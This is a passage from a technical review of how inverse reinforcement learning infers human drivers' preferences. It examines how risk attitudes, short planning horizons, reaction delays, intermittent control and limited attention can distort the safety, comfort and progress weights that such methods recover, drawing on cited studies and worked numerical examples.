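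The gain was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. The fitted envelope gave the leader a 50% to 85% chance of braking, although the true chance was 30%. When the cars were close, the model correctly predicted that this driver would brake, while the baseline predicted that the gap would shrink further. The baseline did better at a few moments when the cars were far apart and little was at stake. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths back, the envelope showed no clear bias, and the two models performed almost equally well.

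The choice of model also changed the weights, though not always in the same direction:

| Weight | Cautious driver, risk-sensitive | Cautious driver, baseline | Another driver, risk-sensitive | Another driver, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Falling behind | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |

For the driver in the last two columns, the baseline weights closeness, relative to falling behind, about seven times as heavily as the risk-sensitive model does. For the cautious driver, it weights closeness about half as heavily. Ignoring risk sensitivity can therefore overstate or understate how much people care about safety, so no single correction would fix the weights for every driver.

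This is the best evidence here that a risk-sensitive model predicts driving better, because the baseline is fair and the test uses a separate minute of driving. But it doesn't show whether the participants disliked risk or misjudged the probabilities, which the baseline assumes they knew even though nobody had told them. The driver in the last two columns acted as if braking was very unlikely, which looks more like a mistaken belief than an aversion to risk. An expected-cost model with one fitted set of probabilities per person would help distinguish these explanations.

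The task was also car following rather than merging. The lead car did not react to the participant, whereas a driver on a roundabout may slow down because someone is edging in. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) models this kind of interaction as a game in which an automated car and a human driver approach a conflict point and both value the outcomes according to prospect theory.

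### Learning a driver's attitude to risk during the encounter

All of these methods fit a model to past behaviour, but an automated car usually has no past data on the drivers it meets. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) presents a method for estimating a partner's attitude to risk during the interaction.

The method first prepares policies for partners with different CPT parameters. Smith and Zhang explain this step in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and moves it towards the reward plus the value of what comes next. Smith and Zhang list every possible next state with its probability and use the CPT value of that list instead of the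 average:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [CPT(r + δV(s′)) − Q(s,a)]

Here η is the learning rate, r is the immediate reward, δ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the value of the next state s′. Quantal response then gives the actions of two partners who each take the other into account.

When CPT is applied at every step, the result depends on how long each step is. Suppose a manoeuvre has five stages, each with a 90% chance of success, and pays off only if all five succeed. The true chance of success is 59%. With γ at 0.67, a driver who judges the whole manoeuvre at once gives success a weight of 0.50, but applying the same distortion at each stage reduces that weight to 0.26. A driving model that updates ten times a second could therefore need a very different γ from one that treats a merge as a single gamble.

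During the interaction, the agent updates its beliefs about its partner by Bayes' rule. The project's code repository, *risky overcooked*, includes a simulation with risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking partners. To illustrate the update with invented numbers, suppose a cautious driver takes a certain gap 20% of the time and a bold driver takes it 60% of the time. If both types are equally common, seeing a driver take the gap raises the probability that the driver is bold from 50% to 75%. This evidence is useful, but the encounter may end before the driver reveals any more, and a cautious driver who is running late could act just as boldly.

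Smith and Zhang found that simulated agents coordinated better with a partner of unknown risk attitude when they used this method than when they assumed the partner was rational. The tests did not involve driving. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) attempts the harder task of inferring rewards, depth of reasoning and CPT parameters together, but it also does not simulate driving, only two agents walking out of a room.

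In their workshop paper, Smith and Zhang also report that a robot that expected the wrong attitude to risk earned less reward with its partner, completed fewer tasks and lost the partner's trust over time in joint-pursuit games with 38 people. The experimenters made people cautious by telling them that a large penalty was likely, or bold by telling them that a small one was unlikely. This changed people's beliefs about the danger rather than their attitude to risk, so the result applies to any wrong prediction of how cautious someone will be. An automated car that mistakes a cautious driver for a bold one might wait for the driver to merge when they won't, and the opposite mistake could be dangerous.

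## How far ahead do drivers plan, and what does a short horizon do to the inferred reward?

A driver's attitude to risk affects only their response to dangers within their planning horizon. Late braking may therefore come from a short horizon, and an analyst who assumes a long one will attribute it to the reward instead.

### Cut-offs, discounting and replanning

Reward models represent foresight with a discount function d(t), which says how much a reward t seconds ahead counts now. The driver prefers the plan with the highest total Σ d(t)r(t). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three common forms. With example values for their parameters, the weights are:

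| Discount function | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 3 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, γᵗ with γ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + kt) with k = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Kim and colleagues prove that no exponential discount can reproduce a cut-off, because exponential weights shrink but never reach zero. The difference matters most for crashes. A crash penalty of 10,000 points eight seconds ahead still counts for about 1,700 points with the exponential weights in the table, but for nothing with the cut-off.

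Replanning concerns how often the driver makes a new plan. A driver with a moving window plans the next three seconds, carries out the first fraction of a second, then plans another three seconds from the new position. Engineers call this model predictive control. When a hazard enters the window, the driver drops the earlier plan, even though the reward has not changed.

Only exponential discounting guarantees that the plan that looks best now will still look best later. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a person who discounts by 1/(1 + t) and considers joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after. The person joins because the discounted total is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. One step later, exercising counts for the full −16 and the benefits for only 15, so the person goes home. An analyst modelling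 this person has to decide whether the person foresees the change of mind. Skalse and Abate also prove that when people do not discount exponentially, their behaviour generally contains too little information about the reward to identify the best policy. The proof allows rewards of any form, so a reward with only a few features may be easier to identify.

A driver with a short planning horizon can still drive cautiously. They may have learned that being ten metres behind a much slower car usually leads to hard braking, and may avoid that position without imagining what comes next. For this driver, the horizon limits only how far ahead they plan step by step.

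### A slow car four seconds ahead

In an invented example, a driver at 30 m/s is 40 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s. If neither driver acts, they will collide in four seconds. The gentlest steady braking that avoids this is 10²/(2 × 40), or 1.25 m/s². A driver who plans only three seconds ahead and cares only about collisions doesn't foresee this one and holds speed. A second later the gap is 30 metres and the collision is three seconds away, so the driver now foresees it and has to brake at 1.67 m/s² or more. A one-second reaction delay could produce the same recording.

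To see the effect on the weights, suppose that holding speed for that extra second gains one point of progress but adds half a unit of risk, because the driver gets closer to the slow car. The driver is noisily optimal with β = 1 and has a true weight on risk of −4. If the driver counts all the risk, holding speed scores 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1 relative to braking now, and the driver holds speed 27% of the time. If the driver counts none of the risk, holding speed scores +1, and the driver holds speed 73% of the time.

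An analyst who assumes a long horizon looks for the weight θ at which 1 + 0.5θ matches the observed choices:

| Share of extra risk inside the driver's window | Chance of holding speed | Inferred weight on risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | −4 |
| Half | 50% | −2 |
| None | 73% | 0 |

In the bottom row, the driver appears not to care about risk at all. Real reward models usually penalise small time gaps as well as collisions. Because the gap shrinks gradually, some of the risk would fall inside the planning window, and the inferred weight on risk would be too low rather than zero. A driver who brakes late also has to brake harder, and so may seem to care less about comfort too.

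The opposite mistake, assuming too short a horizon, inflates the inferred weight on safety. Suppose the driver counts all the risk but the analyst's model includes only half of it. The analyst then needs a weight of −8 to explain why the driver holds speed only 27% of the time. Chan and colleagues found with simulated drivers that short foresight can make the reward easier to infer if the analyst knows the horizon.

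### Even a small error can matter

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the inferred reward can rank policies very differently from the true reward, however small the error in the assumed discount factor. A wrong value of β does not cause this problem.

This happens because adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged for any function h of the state. If the driver's γ is 0.98 per step, the addition is 0.98h(s′) − h(s). For an analyst who assumes a γ of 0.99, this equals 0.99h(s′) − h(s), which would change nothing, plus −0.01h(s′), which penalises reaching states where h is high. If h is 500 points higher in one lane than in another, the penalty is five points larger there. The recorded driving is the same for every h, so the analyst cannot detect the error, and h can be arbitrarily large.

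Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid this worst case, as long as the true reward is still among them. A weighted sum of speed, acceleration and time gap cannot match most functions h, so it is probably less fragile than their theorem suggests. But as the slow-car example shows, even a simple reward can be badly wrong when the horizon is off by a second.

### Ozkan and Ma's variable horizon

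Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, let the planning horizon vary within one person's driving. A single driver in a simulator followed another car through nine scenarios, including cruising and stop-and-go traffic, and repeated each one 30 times. Ozkan and Ma fitted the model to 225 of the 270 recorded trajectories and tested it on the other 45.

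They cut the driving into 12-second segments and tried horizons of two, three and four seconds on each. For the three-second horizon, they divided each segment into four pieces. At the start of each piece, the modelled driver begins with the recorded position, speed and acceleration and plans a smooth path for the next three seconds. The fitting adjusts the reward weights to bring the features of the planned paths closer to those of the recorded ones, using the approximation that keeps only the best trajectory.

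For each segment, Ozkan and Ma kept the horizon with the smallest final gradient (the remaining mismatch in features), along with its weights. This gave them a distribution of horizons and a separate distribution of weights for each horizon. To predict driving, they sampled from these distributions and replanned over a moving window.

On the test trajectories, the typical error (root mean square) was 1.28 m/s for speed and 0.51 m/s² for acceleration. The results table has no fixed-horizon model for comparison, so these errors do not show whether letting the horizon vary improves prediction.

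The best horizon differed between scenarios, which Ozkan and Ma take as evidence that the driver's cognitive resources vary over time. Their selection method makes this hard to judge, because the choice of horizon may depend on small differences in fit. In their example segment, the weights converged for all three horizons, and all three predicted speed curves approached the real one.

The method may also favour short horizons. A two-second plan restarts from the recorded state six times in a segment, while a four-second plan restarts only three times and has longer to drift from the recording. A longer plan also requires the driver to know more about what the leader will do. A driver who would plan four seconds ahead but cannot predict the leader that far could appear to have a two-second horizon.

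### Foresight that depends on the situation

The overtaking study by Kim and colleagues uses data from an earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues. In that experiment, 47 participants drove a simulated car along a three-lane road with 35 other cars. Every 0.2 seconds, they could speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing.

The task rewarded speed far more than ordinary driving does. Participants earned points in proportion to the square of their speed, up to 144 a second. A crash ended the episode and deducted 200 points, about what a participant earned in 1.4 seconds at top speed. Of the 4,089 episodes, 72% ended in a crash.

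Kim and colleagues used adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks together. The first learns to distinguish the participant's actions from a simulated driver's, and its output is used as the reward. The second controls the simulated driver and learns to increase that reward, which makes the simulated driver's actions harder to distinguish from the participant's.

In the limited-foresight version, four simulated drivers share one reward but add it up over different windows of 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds. Each also has a learned estimate of what happens after its window ends. Another network sets the weight of each simulated driver's predictions in each situation. Kim and colleagues fitted the whole system separately to each participant and held out four of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing.

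| Model | Correct predictions | Average probability given to the real action |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.629 | 0.01 |
| One fixed horizon (2.4 s) | 0.654 | 0.07 |
| Mix of horizons, fixed within each episode | 0.675 | 0.18 |
| Mix of horizons, varying with the situation | 0.718 | 0.22 |
| Direct imitation | 0.794 | 0.54 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 0.794 | 0.51 |

The last column is the geometric mean of the probability given to the real action, calculated from the reported held-out log-likelihoods. Giving each of the five actions an equal chance would score 0.20, and the situation-dependent model scores only slightly higher. It picks the right action 72% of the time, but it must give the real action a very low probability in many of the other cases.

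Direct imitation and the time-to-collision rule have the same accuracy because participants did nothing in 79.4% of the test steps. A model that always predicted "do nothing" would also score 0.794. The limited-foresight model is better than the other reward-based models but less accurate than always predicting "do nothing".

Kim and colleagues report all the intermediate models for one training run, which shows where the improvement came from. Standard adversarial IRL, which includes an extra learned term of the form γh(s′) − h(s), had an accuracy of 0.624. Removing this term while keeping unlimited foresight raised accuracy to 0.646. A single 2.4-second window scored 0.651, an equal mix of the four windows 0.688, and the situation-dependent mix 0.720. Shortening the window alone therefore added only half a percentage point, though it added 1.7 points in another run and improved the likelihood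 much more.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from combining the four simulated drivers. This may be because people really do vary how far ahead they look, but averaging several imperfect models often improves predictions anyway. A mix of four simulated drivers with the same horizon would be a useful control.

The simulated drivers support the mechanism in the slow-car example, since a shorter planning window made their driving look less careful under the same reward. When Kim and colleagues let each one drive alone, those with a 2.4-second window crashed in 87% and 86% of episodes in two training runs, compared with 78% and 77% for those with a 4.8-second window. In the situations that participants had faced, the drivers with the shorter window also chose to slow down less often, at about 4% of steps instead of 6%.

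### Better predictions, much the same reward

Allowing for short foresight changed the inferred reward very little in the highway task, even though short foresight could hide a concern for safety. For each participant, Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the standard and limited-foresight methods gave to every action in a large sample of situations. The average correlation between the two methods was 0.86. When they trained the same method twice, its two rewards correlated at about 0.87 for limited foresight and 0.83 for the standard method, so changing the assumption about foresight made about as much difference as retraining.

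This agreement makes it less likely that assuming unlimited foresight badly distorted the reward in this task. But it is weak evidence about the weight on safety. Kim and colleagues added the same fixed collision penalty of 50 points to the learned reward in both methods, so neither method separately estimated how bad participants thought a crash was. A correlation over all situations can also be high even if the rewards differ in the few moments just before a crash. And the rewards are neural networks, with no separate weights on safety, comfort and progress to compare.

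The two methods may also have differed less in foresight than their names suggest. The training calculation for the simulated drivers reduces the weight on later rewards by about 6% per step, so even without a cut-off, about 77% of the total weight is on the first 4.8 seconds. Simulated drivers with short windows also have a learned estimate of what happens later. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate were perfect, the length of the window would make no difference on average.

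The rewards differed slightly more in a second task, in which 52 people guided a pedestrian across simulated roads. The two methods' rewards correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.80 and 0.85 for repeated runs of the same method. The effect of the horizon on the reward may depend on the task. Assuming limited foresight again improved accuracy, from 0.549 to 0.647, while direct imitation reached 0.689. Kim and colleagues do not treat the learned reward as a participant's true reward or apply it to environments that work differently.

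### Is the best-fitting horizon the driver's own?

On the highway, the fitted planning horizon was longer when another car was close in front than when the lane ahead was clear, by an average of 0.69 steps, or about 0.14 seconds. For individual participants, this difference was only weakly reproducible, with an average correlation of 0.20 between training runs. In the pedestrian task, the horizon was on average shorter near vehicles.

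Kim and colleagues checked their method on simulated participants. The estimated shift was still typically 0.43 steps when the mix of horizons did not depend on the situation, compared with 0.97 steps when it did. The method also ranked the simulated participants fairly well by the size of their shift, but this test used the same four simulated drivers throughout, and retraining those drivers may cause much of the instability in the real data. People who described themselves as more impulsive tended to have larger shifts on the highway (correlation 0.29, p = 0.048), but the measure is too unstable to be a good guide to any one driver's foresight.

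The range of horizons tested also limits what these studies can show. Ozkan and Ma tried two to four seconds, and Kim and colleagues tried 2.4 to 4.8. The best single horizon in the highway task was 2.4 seconds, the shortest tested, so a shorter one might have fitted better. Some everyday driving suggests longer foresight. Kim and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Montgomery and colleagues that recorded each driver's shortest time to collision when braking. The averages for different groups of drivers ranged from 2.5 to 6.4 seconds. Drivers near the top of that range respond to possible collisions more than 4.8 seconds away, although they could be following a learned rule rather than planning.

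Even with a wide range of options, the horizon that predicts best may be shorter than the driver's own. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much value is lost by acting on an inferred reward and discount factor instead of the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

2R/(1 − γ̂)² · √(log(SM/2δ)/2N) + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

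γ₀ is the person's discount factor, γ̂ is the analyst's, R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states and N is the number of observed choices. M is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ̂. A higher γ̂, meaning a longer horizon, allows more such policies, and with little data the analyst can easily choose the wrong one. The first term therefore grows with γ̂, while the second shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The best compromise can be a γ̂ below γ₀, especially when N is small.

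Xu and colleagues recommend choosing the reward and the horizon together by testing them on held-out data. This is sensible for prediction, and their experiments on four tasks support it, but it does not measure how far ahead people look. This limitation is likely to be worst for individual drivers in traffic recordings, which show each car only briefly.

Comparing several people can help separate reward from planning horizon if they want the same things but plan over different horizons. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, show that in many applications this makes both the shared reward and each person's discount factor identifiable. Simple extensions of existing methods can still fail by giving several people the same discount factor. It is doubtful that drivers share a reward, because someone who brakes late may be short-sighted,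 in a hurry, or both.

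## How do reaction delays, intermittent control and limited attention enter a reward model?

Most reward models assume that drivers see everything around them, respond at once and adjust the controls continuously. When these assumptions are wrong, an analyst can mistake a driver's limits for preferences. For example, a driver who brakes late may have planned far enough ahead but acted on old information.

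### Acting on an old view of the road

Without a delay, the probability of each action depends on the state at the moment of acting. With a reaction delay of τ seconds, it depends on an earlier state:

P(a at time t) ∝ exp(βQ(s(t − τ), a))

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward the driver expects after taking action a in state s. This rule is a delayed policy.

Suppose a driver with a reaction delay of one second is travelling at 20 m/s and closing in on a car travelling at 15 m/s. The recording shows the driver starting to brake at a gap of 20 metres, but the driver was responding to the gap one second earlier, which was 25 metres. A model without delay treats the driver as comfortable until the gap shrank to 20 metres.

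In Huang and colleagues' motorway study, the safety feature is e raised to minus the time gap, which equals 0.287 at 25 metres and 0.368 at 20 metres. If the driver brakes as soon as the safety penalty reaches one point, the true weight on safety has a magnitude of 1/0.287, or about 3.5. The model without delay uses the 20-metre value and gives 1/0.368, or about 2.7, so the driver seems to care 22% less about safety than they actually do.

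This error disappears if the driver allows for the delay. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, assume that drivers know they react late and work out where the cars will be by the time they act:

anticipated gap = s(t − τ) − τΔv(t − τ)

where s is now the gap and Δv the closing speed. In the example, the anticipated gap is 25 − 1 × 5 = 20 metres. A driver who brakes for that reason really has chosen 20 metres, and the model without delay recovers the right weight. The size of the error therefore depends on how well drivers anticipate as well as on how slowly they react.

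Anticipation fails when something unexpected happens. If the leader starts braking at 2 m/s² just after the driver's last look, the gap a second later is 19 metres instead of 20, and the closing speed is 7 m/s instead of 5. The driver expected to be four seconds from a collision but is only 2.7 seconds away. Delay is therefore most likely to distort the inferred weight on safety in sudden conflicts, which are also the most informative about that weight.

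In simulations of 100 cars in a line, Treiber and colleagues found that small disturbances died out with reaction times of up to 0.8 seconds if each driver watched only the car in front. If each driver watched the five cars ahead, the limit rose to 1.3 seconds. The resulting traffic closely resembled that of a simpler model with neither delay nor anticipation, which may explain why models without delay often work well. Anticipation could therefore offset delay, but the simulations don't measure how much real drivers anticipate.

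Some drivers on German motorways follow at time gaps as short as 0.3 seconds, less than any plausible reaction time. Treiber and colleagues suggest that people drive this close partly by watching cars further ahead. A reward model that includes only the car in front would make such a driver look almost indifferent to safety.

### Why the delay is hard to estimate

An analyst can try a range of delays, refit the reward weights for each, and keep the delay that gives the highest likelihood on held-out data. This works best when traffic changes suddenly, because in steady traffic the state a second ago is almost the same as the present one, and many delays fit about equally well.

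The delay also depends on the task. Markkula, Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, found that a delay of about 0.2 seconds worked well for steering. For car following, *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) assumes reaction times that vary between drivers around a mean of 1.2 seconds. Even for one driver, a single value of τ probably averages quick and slow responses.

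If the analyst leaves reaction delay out of the model, some of its effect looks like noise. A driver who reacts a second late holds speed for a second after the leader brakes, which suggests a low weight on safety, and keeps braking for a second after the leader speeds up, which suggests a high one. No single safety weight explains both, so the fitted β falls.

A preference for smooth driving is harder to distinguish from a delay. Suppose one driver copies the leader's speed exactly but a second late, while another responds at once but gradually, closing 63% of any difference in speed within a second. If the leader's speed rises and falls every 20 seconds, the gradual driver lags by 0.97 seconds and varies in speed only 5% less than the leader, so the two drivers look nearly the same. If the cycle takes four seconds, the gradual driver lags by only 0.64 seconds and smooths out almost half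 the variation. Fast changes in speed can therefore help distinguish a delay from a preference for smoothness, but analysts often remove them when they clean noisy recordings.

A delay can also affect the estimated weight on comfort more than the weight on safety. In a driving simulator, *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations* blocked drivers' view for two seconds and told them to brake only when it cleared. They braked later but harder, and the smallest gap hardly changed. An analyst unaware of the delay would conclude that these drivers keep their distance but don't mind braking hard. Because the drivers were told to wait, the result shows how people compensate for a delay but is little evidence of how long they would delay on their own.

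### Holding an action until the error is noticeable

When a driver holds the pedal still for two seconds at a time, the current action is on average one second out of date. Treiber and colleagues found that updating simulated drivers' actions only every two seconds had about the same effect as a one-second reaction time. Intermittent control can therefore look like delay even if the driver reacts quickly once a correction begins.

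*A Bounded Rational Driver Model* (Lubashevsky, Wagner and Mahnke, 2002) presents a car-following model in which drivers cannot compute the best path exactly or follow it continuously. Instead, they pick an acceleration, hold it, and correct it when the situation has drifted too far from what they want.

The acceleration the driver would ideally choose is

a* = −(1/T)[(v − V) − (g/T)(h − h*)]

where v and V are the speeds of the driver and the leader, h is the gap and h* is the desired gap. T is about one second and g is 0.2 in their simulation. Driving 1 m/s too fast therefore calls for braking at 1 m/s², and so does being five metres too close.

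The actual acceleration a moves towards a* at a rate that depends on the correction time Tc:

da/dt = −(a − a*)/Tc + noise

The correction time depends in turn on how noticeable the error is:

Φ = [(v − V)²/T² + g²(h − h*)²/T⁴ + a²]/a_c²

Here a_c is the smallest acceleration error that matters to the driver, about 0.3 m/s². When Φ is well below one, the driver mostly leaves the pedals alone. Above one, corrections quickly become frequent. With the parameters of the simulation, and with the gap as desired and no acceleration, the correction times are:

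| Difference from leader's speed (m/s) | Φ | Correction time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

A one-metre error in the gap has the same effect as a 0.2 m/s error in speed. The driver responds to this gap error about 17 times more slowly than to one of two metres or more. An analyst who fits a reward only to steady following, where most errors are small, would conclude that this driver hardly cares about the gap. Data from a sudden slowdown would give the gap a much larger weight for the same driver.

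The simulated driver also keeps drifting closer to and farther from a leader at constant speed, with a period of about ten seconds. Real drivers drift in a similar way. Lubashevsky and colleagues doubt that a constant reaction delay explains this, because the physical delay seems too short and a constant delay ignores the state of the traffic. However, their evidence for the model is only a visual comparison with recordings from one instrumented car on a German motorway. They chose a_c by the same comparison and say the model still needs thorough testing.

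A reward can also produce this behaviour without any limit on what the driver notices. If the reward penalises the effort of each pedal correction, a driver who clearly sees a one-metre error may still decide it isn't worth correcting. It is hard to tell from car-following data alone whether a driver is doing this or hasn't noticed the error, although a driver who has noticed it should become more precise if paid to be.

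### Steering and braking in steps

Recorded steering gives more direct evidence of intermittent control. Markkula (2014) proposed that drivers steer and brake in separate adjustments, making each one only after accumulating enough evidence that it is needed. In the 2017 study, Markkula and colleagues tested this idea on steering in a simulator. Fifteen ordinary drivers kept their lane on a straight rural road at about 97 km/h, and eight professional test drivers circled on packed snow as fast as they could without losing control.

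The recorded steering wheel angle did not change in 91.1% of time steps on the straight road and 45.8% on the snow. These figures alone are weak evidence of intermittent control, because the simulator recorded the angle 60 times a second but only to the nearest 0.1 degrees. Even if the wheel turned steadily at one degree a second, the recorded angle would not change in about five out of six steps.

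The stronger test was to rebuild the whole steering record from bell-shaped adjustments that each lasted about 0.4 seconds and differed only in timing and size. About 1.1 adjustments a second were enough on the straight road, and 2.0 on the snow. For 99% of the time, the rebuilt steering angle was within 0.33 degrees of the real one on the road and within 5 degrees on the snow. The individual adjustments were also visible in most of the lane keeping and in the staircase-like steering on snow. They were less obvious in a lane-keeping recording with more frequent adjustments, where the rebuilt angle was also less accurate.

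In their model, the size of each adjustment is proportional to

ε = perceived error − predicted error

The predicted error is the error the driver expects to remain while earlier adjustments take effect. Without this prediction, a driver who had just turned the wheel would see that the car was still off course and turn it again. Including the prediction improved the fit to the sizes of real adjustments without adding free parameters. Triggering adjustments by accumulated evidence also matched their timing better than triggering them at a fixed error threshold.

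Intermittent control complicates reward inference because it can "masquerade" as continuous control, a phrase Markkula and colleagues take from earlier work. When they fitted a standard continuous steering model to the same data, the fitted responses were a compromise, too weak when drivers were turning the wheel and too strong when they were holding it still. Fitting a continuous reward model would probably produce a similar compromise, and the periods of stillness would be mistaken for tolerance of error or dislike of steering.

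Intermittent control also reduces how much an analyst can learn from a recording. Thirty seconds of lane keeping contain 1,800 samples but only about 33 adjustments. An analyst who treats every sample as an independent, noisily optimal choice will be far too confident in the fitted weights.

The evidence on braking is more mixed. *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control* (Svärd and colleagues, 2017) models braking as separate adjustments in response to looming, the growth of the image of the car ahead as the driver closes in. The review *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reports that this hand-tuned model reproduced faster and steeper braking when looming was stronger, but braked later than real drivers in near-crashes. A later version, in *Computational modeling of driver pre-crash brake response, with and without off-road glances* (2021), also allows for drivers looking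 away from the road, and its parameters come from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

### Drivers taking over from automation

Delay and poor perception matter most when a driver has just stopped reading or watching a video. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, studied the first seconds after an automated car hands over control. (They are not the team behind the roundabout study.) In a simulator, 41 people each took over 32 times, for a total of 1,312 takeovers. The car was travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks in its lane, and drivers had four to ten seconds' warning. About a quarter of the takeovers ended in a collision.

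Their simulated driver is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. It has three human limits:

- Its estimates of distance contain random errors, which grow with distance up to a maximum of between zero and five metres.
- It loses c · tanh(1/TTC) points at each step while closing in on the car ahead, where TTC is the estimated time to collision. This represents aversion to looming.
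- Its actions take effect after a delay of up to two seconds: a_exec(t) = a(t − t_d).

The learner receives the values of these limits as inputs, so it can learn to compensate for them, for example by acting earlier when its delay is long. While a real driver is in control, the method compares the last half-second of driving with simulations under 20 sets of values. It then uses the best estimate to predict the next three seconds.

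To test the method, Sun and colleagues replayed 200 takeovers that had ended in a collision and checked how early each model predicted it.

| Model | At least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive model with human limits | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learner without them | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

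These gains are large, but every test case was a collision. A model that always predicted a crash would score 100%, and without results for safe takeovers we can't tell how many false alarms the adaptive model would give. The comparison also doesn't show which limit helped, because the adaptive model has three limits and keeps updating them, while the ordinary learner has none. Testing a version with fixed limits would show how much of the gain comes from the updating.

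Sun and colleagues also compared the inferred limits with eye-tracking data. On average, more than 75% of the periods with unusually high perceptual error overlapped with unusual eye movements, as did about 66% of the periods with high looming aversion. But they defined unusual eye movements broadly. For one measure of how widely the driver's gaze was spread, the definition included the lowest 10% and the highest 25% of values, so at least a third of the time counted as unusual. Any overlap, however brief, counted as a match. They didn't report how often matches would occur by chance, and they didn't check the delay against the eye-tracking data.

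The researchers set nearly all the reward weights by hand, so the study does not infer what drivers want. The exception is c, which they describe as a cognitive parameter although it is part of the reward. It can also dominate the other weights. With c at its maximum of 10 and four seconds to a collision, the looming penalty is about 24 points a second, compared with a single penalty of 8 points for crashing. A driver with a high c is overreacting if looming aversion is a bias, but acting sensibly if it is part of how much people value safety. Choosing between these interpretations requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

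### What the driver failed to notice

Drivers may also respond late, or not at all, because they are not attending to the relevant object. *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* (Pekkanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2018) models distracted drivers who look at the car ahead only occasionally. Between looks, these drivers act on an internal picture of the traffic.

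In an invented example, a driver notices a cyclist 70% of the time. The driver brakes 95% of the time after noticing the cyclist and 5% of the time otherwise, or 68% of the time overall. With β at one, the driver's choices after noticing the cyclist imply that the reward for braking exceeds the reward for carrying on by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points. An analyst who assumes that the driver always notices the cyclist calculates a difference of log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75 points, and so infers only about a quarter of the driver's actual concern for the cyclist.

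Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to separate attention from reward. Their simulated driver plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. Let C be the set of objects the driver attends to. The probability of attending to this set is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the true reward the driver earns by planning with only the objects in C. The number of objects, |C|, represents the mental effort of keeping track of them. H(C) is a bias towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may have a habit of ignoring ice.

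The analyst does not see C, so the probability of a recorded trajectory adds up all the possibilities:

P(trajectory) = Σ P(trajectory given C) · P(C)

The method then takes the reward as given and looks for the biases in attention that make the recorded driving most likely. This reverses standard IRL, which infers the reward under a fixed assumption about attention.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated driver on a small grid. Driving on ice has no direct penalty, but the car slips sideways 40% of the time and may hit a traffic cone or a parked car. A driver who ignores ice goes straight over it. They gave standard IRL the true reward and let it fit the noise, the discount factor and added bonuses for driving on ice. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one mainly crossed the first, behaved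 more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

This shows that a reward cannot always account for the effects of limited attention, but Banerjee and colleagues chose the scene to show this. Standard IRL might do better in other scenes or with a more flexible reward. For example, a separate bonus for each icy square could fit this road more closely but would help little on a road with ice somewhere else.

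They then checked whether their method could recover known biases. On the grid, it recovered biases about ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that simulated drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving. Attention to the greatest dangers may therefore be the hardest to measure from ordinary driving.

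In a larger test, the team simulated 215 drivers in ten real road scenes from Waymo's recordings. Each driver attended to only one other vehicle at a time, with biases that depended on that vehicle's position and motion. The method recovered these biases reliably from 80 trajectories per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. That is more than 50 times as long as a vehicle's typical highD recording, and the team had chosen scenes with a lot of interaction.

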